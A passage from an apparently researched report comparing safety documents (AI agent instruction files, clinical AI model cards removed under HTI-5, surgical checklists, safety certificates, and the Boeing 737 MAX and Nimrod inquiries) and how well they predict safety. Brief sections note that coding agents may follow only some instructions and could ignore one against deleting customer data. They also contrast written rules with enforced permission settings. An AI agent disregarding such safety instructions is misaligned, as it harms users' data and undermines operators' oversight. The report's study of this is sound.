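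One warning did seem to help. One project's file mentioned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This covers only five tasks and could be luck, but it makes sense because the warning gives the reader a fact that is hard to guess, like the note in GitLab's runbook about its backup provider's limited capacity.

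Studies that give an agent a whole file or nothing can't show which instructions matter. More recent work has therefore studied the instructions within the files. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) compares categories of instruction, and *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measures compliance with individual instructions. The latter found that compliance was strongly bimodal, with rates clustering around two very different levels instead of around the average.

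An 80% compliance rate could mean that agents follow each instruction in a file four times out of five, or that they always follow 80% of the instructions and never follow the rest. The difference matters a lot for safety, because in the second case the file could seem to work well while the agent ignored an instruction not to delete customer data.

Most of these files don't cover security. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a survey of 2,303 of them in which 14.8% had any security-related content. It also distinguishes a written rule from a built-in control, such as a permission setting. A rule against opening a folder of passwords works only if the agent remembers and obeys it, whereas a working permission setting blocks the attempt. Someone judging a system's safety from its instruction files should therefore ask which rules the software enforces.

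### Faster repairs and less harm

Nearly all of these studies measured how quickly somebody dealt with an incident or whether an agent completed a task. For an outage, time is a reasonable proxy for harm. If a failure affects the same number of customers every hour, shortening it from 19 hours to 13 prevents about a third of the disruption. But if an attacker copies a database in the first ten minutes, responding six hours sooner may not protect anyone. Stevens and colleagues accounted for this by counting a response as successful only if it took less than 140 minutes, an estimate of how long many attackers need to spread through a network. However, they simulated the attacks, so there was no actual harm to measure.

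Average repair time can rise when a system becomes safer. In the invented example, the 100 incidents took 160 hours in total, an average of 1.6 hours each. Suppose the company fixes the underlying cause of the 60 recurring incidents that had guides. The remaining 40 take 100 hours. Total repair time falls by 37.5%, but the average rises to 2.5 hours because the easy incidents are gone. An outsider ranking companies by time to mitigate would therefore rate this one lower after the improvement.

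Tests of coding agents have a similar gap, because an agent passes if its code works, even if it broke a security rule along the way. Gloaguen and colleagues leave the effect of instruction files on security to future research. None of these studies covers a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. If no alert fires, or an employee notices the problem but doesn't escalate it, there is no repair time to record.

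## Clinical AI: a required model card and the tools it described

Since January 2025, US rules have required a kind of model card inside the software that doctors and nurses use. A clinician deciding whether to trust a prediction about a patient can, in principle, look up how the developer built and tested the tool. The requirement ends on December 28, 2026, partly because the regulator concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards.

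### A card inside the patient record

Hospitals keep notes, test results and prescriptions in electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification program for this software. The program is voluntary for developers, but almost every non-federal acute care hospital and roughly three in four office-based doctors use certified products, according to federal figures cited in a California Department of Justice (2026) letter opposing the removal of the model cards.

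In January 2024 ONC finalized the HTI-1 rule, which made the cards a condition of certification. The rule covered any tool that learns patterns from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. Some of these tools warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others predict who will miss an appointment. The definition also includes language models that draft clinical notes.

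The software had to offer 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool, which ONC called *source attributes*. Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), lists the main ones, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Simpler tools that follow fixed rules, such as a reminder to book a follow-up appointment, needed only 13.

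Vendors had to complete the card for every tool they supplied and provide fields for tools that a hospital had built or bought elsewhere. A vendor could enter "unknown" for some attributes, and ONC advised clinicians to treat a missing answer as a signal about the tool's quality. HTI-1 also required vendors to analyze and reduce the risks of their predictive tools in eight areas, including validity, fairness and privacy, and to publish a summary of how they did so.

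ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), a leaflet from the month before the cards arrived, urged clinicians to tell their managers and vendors, "show me the source attributes!" But each hospital decided who could see the cards and where they appeared, and clinicians had no duty to read them. A doctor who never opened a card may have thought it useless, or may have had no access to it.

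### The regulator changes its mind

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed removing the cards as part of a broader deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which it finalized on October 26, 2026. According to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), the rule drops 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises another seven. The criterion containing the cards is one of the seven. Vendors also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification.

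The proposal gives no count of how often people opened the cards, which would be the best evidence about readers. In the Federal Register (2025), ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed an attribute. It also reported, citing a letter from the EHR Association, the vendors' trade body, that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards. Vendors know their customers well, but they were also paying for the cards, and they sent the letter in April 2025, less than four months after the cards appeared.

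Nonalgorithmic reports that by the final rule, ONC's reasons included the more definite claim that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. The blog agrees but, like ONC, has no figures. The claim is plausible because clinicians have little time, and many people in other fields ask a colleague before they open a document. It is still a guess, though software could have measured how often clinicians opened the cards.

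A lack of public evidence that hospitals use the cards is only weak evidence that they don't when few people have a reason to publish any. Suppose ONC initially put the chance that hospitals were making real use of the cards at 50%, and that such use had a 20% chance of producing public evidence within a year. Finding none after a year would lower the probability of real use to about 44%. The 20% is invented, but a low figure is plausible because hospitals don't usually publish the minutes of their purchasing meetings. AHIMA (2026), an association of health information professionals, argued that it was too early to tell whether use was low or reports of it were slow to appear.

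ONC's other complaint was that the cards hadn't produced the benefits it expected. When it introduced them, it predicted that hospitals would use them to choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. In the proposal, it wrote that it had found no research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' choices, and it called its earlier assumption about their value "incorrect". But ONC abandoned that forecast without measuring the cards' actual effect.

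The potential costs and benefits are both large. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated net savings of $108.1 million a year, which ONC values at $1.55 billion when counted indefinitely and discounted at 7% a year. Those savings come from the whole rule, so the cards account for only part of them. If the sepsis forecast had been right and the benefit had been spread evenly, it would have been worth up to $300 million a year. The cards would have needed to deliver a little over a third of that to match the savings from all of HTI-5, but nobody knows whether they delivered any of it.

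Some of ONC's reasons don't depend on whether the cards worked. Vendors complained that technology companies selling similar AI outside the certification program faced no such requirement, and ONC conceded that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. It also cited a January 2025 executive order telling agencies to revise rules that conflicted with a policy of American leadership in AI. ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that less compliance work will give developers more time for the technological needs of hospitals and doctors.

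The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, although its initial statement didn't mention the cards.

### Readers away from the bedside

Most public comments on the proposal opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers, because the people who needed the cards were in hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams.

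The American Hospital Association (2026), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, supported this. Hospitals had told it that the requirement was one of the few sources of standard information about AI tools when they were buying and installing them. AHIMA also emphasized purchasing, arguing that the cards help hospitals avoid expensive tools that don't suit their patients. Some doctors may have read the cards too. WEDI, a health technology group, had heard that physicians valued the decision support requirements, though these included more than the cards.

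California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, drew on an inquiry the state opened in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial bias in their algorithms. Many hospitals reported relying on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and they generally couldn't see how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether this reduced the bias. Bonta also wrote as a reader of the cards, since his office enforces health care law and values the information.

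This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but weaker evidence that they used the cards to fill the gap, because the inquiry began more than two years before the cards appeared. Bonta also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But the respondents belonged to an organization that promotes responsible AI, and people often say they value documents they don't read. Bonta's letter is more persuasive where it cites the coalition's own model cards, which the coalition had put into use in 36 health systems. This suggests that at least some hospitals want the cards enough to make an effort. Neither Bonta nor the hospital association describes a case in which a hospital rejected a tool because of its card.

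The dispute makes the distinction between auditor documents and operator documents less clear. A hospital judges the vendor as an outsider when deciding whether to buy a tool, then becomes an operator once it starts using the tool. Different people at the same hospital might use the same card for different decisions.

| Reader | Decision | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing team | Whether to buy the tool | Performance, intended patients, who paid for it |
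| AI governance committee | Whether to switch it on, and for whom | Training data, known risks and limits |
| Safety team | Whether it still works as promised | Original test results, monitoring plan |
| Clinician | What to do for one patient | Intended use, patients for whom it is unreliable |
| State regulator | Whether somebody broke the law | Claims about performance, use of race or sex |

The purchasing team and the regulator read the card as auditors, while the safety team and the clinician read it as operators. The governance committee does some of both. Classifying a document by the decision it supports is therefore more accurate than classifying it by the screen it appears on. HTI-1 put what was mostly an auditor document on the operator's screen, and ONC then judged the document partly by whether operators opened it there.

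The commenters' argument also creates a problem for supporters of the old rule, because if committees were the main readers, vendors didn't need to build the cards into software used during care. They could have sent each hospital a file before it bought the tool and another after each major update. Bonta argued that if some clinicians or hospitals found the cards difficult, ONC should improve them rather than abandon them. A cheaper rule aimed at purchasing teams might have met much of the vendors' objection while preserving most of the benefit.

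Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again whenever the model changes. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask for. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, which is harder without a standard document from the vendor.

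A card can also mislead its readers. Bonta's letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a developer of health care AI over false claims it had made to hospitals and other providers about its products. A purchasing team that trusted such claims on a federally required card might be worse off than one that had no card and ran its own test. But a regulator can check a specific written claim more easily than a salesperson's assurances.

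### Acting on a prediction

A nurse who sees a warning that a patient has a high risk of sepsis needs to know whether to examine the patient again, order a test or call a doctor, and how urgently. Knowing who funded the model won't help much at that moment. The cards were supposed to cover how a tool should be used, but only as one topic among many. A short local protocol would help the nurse more, much as an engineer in an outage needs a runbook more than a system card.

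Some information on a card could change what a clinician does. AHIMA argued that clinicians who know what data a tool uses can decide how much weight to give its advice for a particular patient. If a model was trained on data from very few pregnant women, for example, a doctor might rely on it less for a pregnant patient. But it would be safer for the governance committee to read the card once and switch the tool off for pregnant patients, or add a warning to the alert, than to expect every doctor to look this up at the right moment.

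The instructions for using a prediction can matter as much as the prediction. Bonta's letter describes an algorithm at the University of California San Francisco that identified patients likely to miss an appointment, so that the clinic could book someone else into the same slot. If both patients arrived, one had to wait or leave, and poorer and marginalized patients were double-booked more often than others. The clinic could have used the same prediction to help these patients, by offering a reminder or a ride, and an accurate model card would report the same error rate for either use.

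An operator document can't fix every problem. The same letter describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the US used to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that the algorithm was far less likely to select Black patients. The algorithm's designers had used health care costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

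Even perfect instructions for responding to the score would not have fixed this flaw. The algorithm might also have looked excellent in a performance test, because it could have been very good at predicting cost. The best clue was that the developer had trained the model to predict cost, which a careful auditor could have spotted in an honest description of the training. In this case, if the auditor document existed and a reader thought hard about it, they would learn more about safety from it than from the operator document.

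ONC did require one feature that could have produced evidence from daily use. Certified software had to let clinicians record their response to an alert, such as accepting or overriding it, and let the hospital export those records. But the leaflet describes this feature only for tools that follow fixed rules. For predictive tools, whose alerts a hospital has more reason to question, vendors had to provide 31 fields of description but not an equivalent record of what clinicians did with the output. Clinicians didn't have to leave feedback on either kind of tool, so a record for predictive tools might have been thin, but even a partial one would have helped a safety team decide what to investigate.

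### Sepsis alerts and outside testing

Hospitals can check a vendor's claims with an *external validation*, in which people other than the developer test the model on patients whose data was not used to develop it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine* for a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large health record vendor. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling its sepsis algorithm, which critics had faulted for false alarms.

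Bonta cites both publications as evidence of the risks of clinical algorithms, but they support the case for outside testing at least as well. The criticism and the overhaul both came more than two years before vendors had to supply cards, so the cards contributed to neither. The sequence suggests that outside scrutiny may have pushed Epic to act, although Epic may have had other reasons to update the product.

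A vendor's figure can be accurate and still give hospitals the wrong impression, and sepsis is a good example because the timing of an alert matters so much. Suppose that 100 patients develop sepsis and a model flags 80 of them at some point during their stay. For 50 of those 80, the doctors had already recognized the problem and started treatment. (These numbers are invented.)

| How the tester counts success | Patients | Share of sepsis cases |
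|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient at any time | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Model flags the patient before treatment starts | 30 of 100 | 30% |

The vendor could truthfully report that the model detects 80% of cases, even though a hospital that bought it for early warning would get useful alerts in only 30%. Checking the arithmetic on the card wouldn't reveal the problem, because both figures are correct. The reader needs to know what the developer counted as a success and at what point in the patient's stay. Differences between hospitals can add to the gap. For instance, a model that relies on prompt entry of test results might do worse where staff enter them late.

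A hospital can run its own test, but a small one will struggle to get a precise answer. Suppose sepsis affects 5% of admissions. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would have about 50 cases. If the model caught 40 of them, the observed rate would be 80%, but the 95% interval would run from about 66% to 90%, which is too wide to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. With 400 cases the interval would narrow to about 76% to 84%, but collecting them would take this hospital eight years, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year could collect 400 cases in about five months.

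Small hospitals therefore depend more on tests done by others. HTI-1 required vendors to include information on external validation, which might have helped these hospitals find out whether anyone had tested a tool on patients like theirs. It didn't require anyone to carry out a good test, and an entry of "unknown" would have given a small hospital little more than a warning. Shared testing among several small hospitals would give them more useful evidence than 31 fields completed by the vendor.

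### Overrides and recalls

Records of a tool's use after launch can reveal problems that its vendor didn't expect. Nonalgorithmic contrasts HTI-5 with WISeR, a six-state pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit and published a second batch in October 2026. In the first three months, the government had sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The government hadn't announced these demands.

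In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after people with clinical training reviewed the rest. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. From these figures, an outsider can see how much the result depends on human review and what might happen if a vendor cut reviewers to save money. The 58% isn't necessarily an error rate, because the system may be designed to send any doubtful case to a person. The figures also don't show how many of the AI's approvals were wrong.

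These records are a by-product of operating the system, not a model card or a runbook, and nobody wrote them to impress a customer. A hospital could keep similar records of how often its staff override each tool and how those patients fare, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Its safety team could then compare the records with the vendor's original claims. Override rates need some interpretation, since staff may ignore a good alert when they are busy or accept a bad one when they trust the software too much.

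Recall records can be used to compare many products at once. They are public and don't depend on the opinions of the people who wrote the documents. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined whether reported clinical validation predicted which AI medical devices manufacturers later recalled. But any such comparison has to account for other differences between the devices.

Time on the market is easy to overlook when comparing recall rates for devices with and without reported validation. Suppose every device has a 2% chance of a recall each year, whether or not its maker reported any validation. If reporting has become more common, the devices with reported validation will tend to be newer. If they have been on sale for two years on average and the others for five, about 4% of the first group and 10% of the second will have been recalled. Validation will then seem to cut the risk by more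 than half, even though it has no effect in this example. Researchers can correct for this by comparing recalls per year on the market.

Other differences are harder to remove. Faults are more likely to be found in widely used devices, as they are in popular AI models. A large manufacturer may also have more staff looking for faults, and so recall a product that a smaller company would have left on sale. Careful companies may be more likely to pay for validation. Some companies may also have tested a device without reporting it, which would blur the difference between the two groups.

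Recall data also miss many of the tools that HTI-1 covered. Many prediction tools inside health records fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices, so a bad one may never appear in its recall database. Evidence of harm from those tools has to come from hospitals that track their own patients, or from researchers who get permission to study them.

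## Other hazardous industries: trials, certification data and accident inquiries

Hospitals know much more about some of their own procedures than about the prediction tools they buy. Researchers have tested checklists with surgical teams and counted deaths before and after hospitals introduced the checklists. In other industries, researchers have linked safety certificates to injury records, and public inquiries have reconstructed what companies wrote before a disaster. Almost no comparable evidence exists for AI. Operating rooms and factories are very different from AI companies, but deaths and injuries measure safety far more directly than the number of headings in a model card does.

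### Crisis checklists in simulated operations

A *crisis checklist* lists the steps for handling one emergency during surgery, such as a cardiac arrest. It is the closest medical equivalent of a runbook, and staff use it under similar pressure. These emergencies are rare, so researchers test crisis checklists mainly in simulations. *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance in Simulated Operating Theatre Emergencies* (Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues, 2019) gives the rate of anesthesia-related cardiac arrest as 1.4 per 10,000 among children without heart disease. A hospital that operates on 5,000 such children a year would see one about every 17 months.

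In the best-known test, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues' *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), seventeen operating-room teams handled 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 23% of lifesaving steps without the checklists and 6% with them. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes two similar studies. In a simulated intensive care unit, checklists raised the number of key steps staff performed from 7 to 9. In a simulated surgical ward, staff omitted 33% of critical steps without a written aid and 10% with one.

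Because each of Arriaga's teams worked both with and without the checklists, easy emergencies couldn't make the checklists look good, as easy incidents may have done for Microsoft's troubleshooting guides. The effect is also large. If an emergency requires ten steps and misses are independent, a team that misses 23% of steps will complete all ten only 7% of the time, while a team that misses 6% will do so 54% of the time.

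However, the researchers scored teams mainly on the kind of steps that the checklists contained, so a team might not lose marks for missing something important that its checklist left out. The teams also had a suitable checklist within reach, whereas Microsoft's engineers had to search for the right guide. Siddiqui and colleagues note that people often use these aids inconsistently even when they have them. The experiments are strong evidence that a good operator document can change what people do in an emergency, but weaker evidence that it will on an ordinary night shift.

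### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Routine surgery is common enough for researchers to count deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The team goes through them aloud at three points during the procedure.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after each hospital introduced a surgical safety checklist. The review *Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%.

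Many health systems then adopted the surgical safety checklist. Ontario's government required hospitals to publish how often they used one, and the hospitals reported near-universal compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with the three months after. It is the largest of the 13 studies in a 2024 review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

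| Study | Patients before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes: eight hospitals worldwide | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach: 101 hospitals in Ontario | About 109,000 and 106,000 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the small drop in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the interval excludes anything close to the 47% fall in the earlier study.

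The hospitals' compliance reports may have been accurate only in a narrow sense, since a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is out of the room. Publishing the figures gave hospitals a reason to get the form completed, whether or not the team had the conversation it was supposed to prompt. This would be decoupling, and it would have made a document written for operators partly one for auditors. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, which drew on observations of operations, found that teams often did not fully comply and that compliance differed between surgical specialties. Nobody has comparable observations for all of Ontario's hospitals.

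To estimate roughly how much superficial use could matter, suppose that using the checklist properly cuts deaths by 47% and merely ticking the boxes has no effect. Ontario's 9% fall in the odds of death would then mean that teams used it properly in about one operation in five. Even a 20% fall, the most favorable end of the interval, would mean proper use in fewer than half.

But the 47% may not apply to Ontario. Its hospitals started with less than half the death rate of those in Haynes's study, so they probably had less room to improve. Haynes's eight hospitals had also joined a research project that helped them introduce the checklist, whereas Ontario's were responding to a policy and had little time to change their habits. Haynes's study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes or from staff taking more care because researchers were watching.

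Later studies also vary. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, includes one of 965 orthopedic patients in Britain. Complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6% and deaths from 1.9% to 1.6%, but both changes could easily be due to chance. In a US study of 6,935 patients, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, with no significant change in six other specialties. Even if the checklist had no effect, testing seven specialties at the usual 5% threshold would give a 30% chance of at least one significant result.

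Gama, Backman and Oliveira (2022), in *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality*, examined checklist completion in urgent colorectal operations at a hospital in Ottawa, along with the reasons staff gave for not using the checklist. Comparing patients whose teams did and didn't complete it can mislead, because teams may skip items when a patient is getting worse, and those patients are more likely to die anyway. A hospital could avoid this problem by having someone watch how teams use the checklist in randomly chosen operations.

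An AI developer could produce the same kind of compliance figure as Ontario's hospitals. If it reported that engineers had followed the runbook in 99% of incidents, an outsider would still need to know what counted as following it and who had checked.

### Safety certificates and injuries

The best statistics on documents written for auditors come from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. To get a certificate, a company had to set up processes for tasks such as identifying hazards and training staff, keep records, and satisfy an outside auditor, but it did not have to achieve a particular injury rate.

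Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, examined whether certified workplaces were safer. Their 2021 working paper, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes how they combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with detailed injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certification then reduced injury and illness cases by about 20%.

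To separate the two, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. The invented figures below, in injury cases per 100 workers, show why this is necessary.

| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 4.0 | 2.88 | −28% |
| Uncertified workplaces | 5.0 | 4.5 | −10% |

A customer comparing the two groups afterward would find 36% fewer cases at the certified workplaces, but part of that gap existed before certification. Cases at the certified workplaces fell by 28%, while injuries elsewhere fell by 10%. After allowing for that general fall, certification reduced cases by 20%, because 0.72 divided by 0.9 is 0.8.

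A customer choosing a supplier can use the whole 36% gap, but a government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs the 20% figure, and even that might not apply to companies forced to certify. The study is therefore evidence that certification helps predict how companies compare and that it has a causal effect, which few studies of AI documentation have tried to measure.

Matching can't remove every difference. A company might seek certification just after hiring a better safety manager, who would have cut injuries anyway. Employers also report their own injuries to the bureau, and certification could lead them to record minor cases more carefully or discourage staff from reporting them. The study is still much stronger than the earlier research on such systems, which Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) reviewed in *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management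 system interventions*. They found mostly favorable results but considered the evidence too weak to recommend for or against the systems.

Most injuries in such data are everyday ones, like falls and strained backs, and a company can be good at preventing these while neglecting a much greater danger. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken its improving personal injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it treated a falling rate of offensive answers as evidence that its model wouldn't help with a cyberattack.

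### What auditors ask companies to fix

The certification study doesn't show which part of the process prevents injuries. If the auditors were preventing them, one would expect auditors to find serious hazards and make companies deal with them.

*Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined the corrective actions that followed safety audits. Most of the actions concerned documents and other parts of the management system, such as a missing signature or an outdated form, and few dealt directly with a physical danger. A company could complete every action without making the work any safer. One likely reason so few actions addressed physical dangers is that auditors often use generic criteria that don't reflect a site's main risks.

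People in the industry are more positive about audits. Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* reports a survey in which a sizable majority thought audits offered more than a site's assessment of itself, because auditors' probing uncovers major hazards the site didn't know about. Respondents were more divided on whether people expected too much of audits, and whether immediate, visible hazards crowded out complicated ones. Risktec is a safety consultancy, and a survey of opinions can't show how many accidents audits prevented. But it suggests that a study of corrective actions may miss some of audits' value.

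The two findings are also compatible with a 20% fall in injuries. Managers who know an auditor is coming may repair a dangerous machine beforehand, so the auditor finds only paperwork problems. A list of minor corrections could therefore come from a safe site or from a superficial audit. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by recording what companies repaired before the visit and tracking injuries after it.

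If preparation brings most of the benefit in AI too, a published system card could look unremarkable even though the requirement to write it had made the model safer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike trials and statistics, which give averages, an inquiry can compare several documents about the same failure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes*, Democratic staff wrote the report and the committee's Republicans didn't endorse it. But much of the account comes from Boeing's emails and from other investigations.

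Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to pitch up in some maneuvers. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

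Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, a group of employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, while still using the name MCAS inside the company.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. On March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that could move it by 2.5 degrees and operate at lower speeds. According to the committee's timeline, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a little over three hours later, asking to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew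 about it.

The table compares Boeing's own records with what it gave the regulator and the pilots.

| Fact about MCAS | Inside Boeing | Certification documents for the FAA | Pilots' manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was new to commercial aircraft | Staff discussed how to avoid emphasizing this | Boeing presented it mainly as part of Speed Trim | Left out |
| The redesign let it act at lower speeds | Managers approved the change | Boeing didn't update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment | Left out |
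| It relied on one sensor at a time | An engineer questioned this in December 2015 | Too little detail about inputs to make the FAA's technical staff aware | Left out |
| A slow response by the pilot could be catastrophic | Six versions of an internal document included this | Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds | Left out |

Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was probably the most serious flaw in the safety assessment. Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS failure like a familiar fault, a runaway stabilizer. But a failed sensor also set off several alarms, and Boeing didn't test how pilots would respond to all of them at once. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about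 this test.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says it told regulators many times that the system would operate at lower speeds, and that FAA staff saw this in test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS by name and sometimes described it as new. But a joint review by aviation authorities from several countries found that separate groups each received only fragments of the information, so the FAA struggled to see what it meant.

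The FAA's review was also weak. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. Its guidance on how fast pilots react supported Boeing's assumption, but the joint review found no studies to back that guidance. After the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review concluding that an independent reader couldn't have understood the whole system from the safety assessment, yet they found no breach of the rules. A document written for auditors can therefore meet the requirements and still be too fragmented for an auditor to use.

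Boeing's chief executive defended the manual by saying that pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft and didn't need extra details about its systems. That principle is reasonable for a manual, and GitLab's runbooks follow a similar one. But the Indonesian investigators of the first crash noted that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabilizer more slowly. Knowing that MCAS existed could have helped them recognize the fault.

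A better manual might not have been enough, because investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected MCAS activations. A safer design would have helped more. On the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, MCAS used at least two sensors, could act only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls. A good safety assessment would have given the FAA grounds to demand a similar design.

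On the 737 MAX, both kinds of document failed, and for related reasons. Boeing wanted to avoid additional certification work and training, so it had an incentive to play down MCAS to both regulators and pilots. When documents fail for related reasons, the second is less likely to reveal what the first leaves out. In the simple model of document quality set out earlier, an outsider picked the safer company 75% of the time using the operator document alone and 80% using both, assuming that the errors in the two documents were unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure with both documents falls to about 76%.

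The best information was in emails and working documents, but even people inside Boeing missed it. The project's chief engineer, who approved MCAS, told the committee that he hadn't known about the single sensor, the possibility of repeated activation or the ten-second test. In 2016 another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor failed, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. An outsider with access to Boeing's files would have needed to find the right document and realize that this reply was wrong.

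### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in midair. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why a safety case completed the year before the accident had not prevented it.

The design had been dangerous since about 1969, when the manufacturer fitted the hot pipe, and the manufacturer's modifications in about 1979 and 1989 added to the risk. Fuel leaks occurred in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

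The safety case did contain an entry for the fire hazard, numbered H73. Several groups then failed to deal with it:

1. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". H73 was in both groups.
2. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained open.
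3. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.
4. The Ministry of Defence's project team also failed to read the reports carefully. It then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and wrongly classed H73 as "tolerable".

Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. This seems to fit Hutchinson and colleagues' idea of an enabling device, a document that people manage instead of the hazard. But the document was still useful, because anyone who counted the open hazards in it would have known that the analysis was incomplete. The safety case failed partly because its writers did poor work and partly because the people paid to check it didn't read it.

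Haddon-Cave criticized the project team for not involving enough operators in BAE Systems' work. Crews and mechanics would probably have known more than an office-based analyst about where fuel leaked in practice. Involving them might have made the document written for auditors more accurate without changing its purpose.

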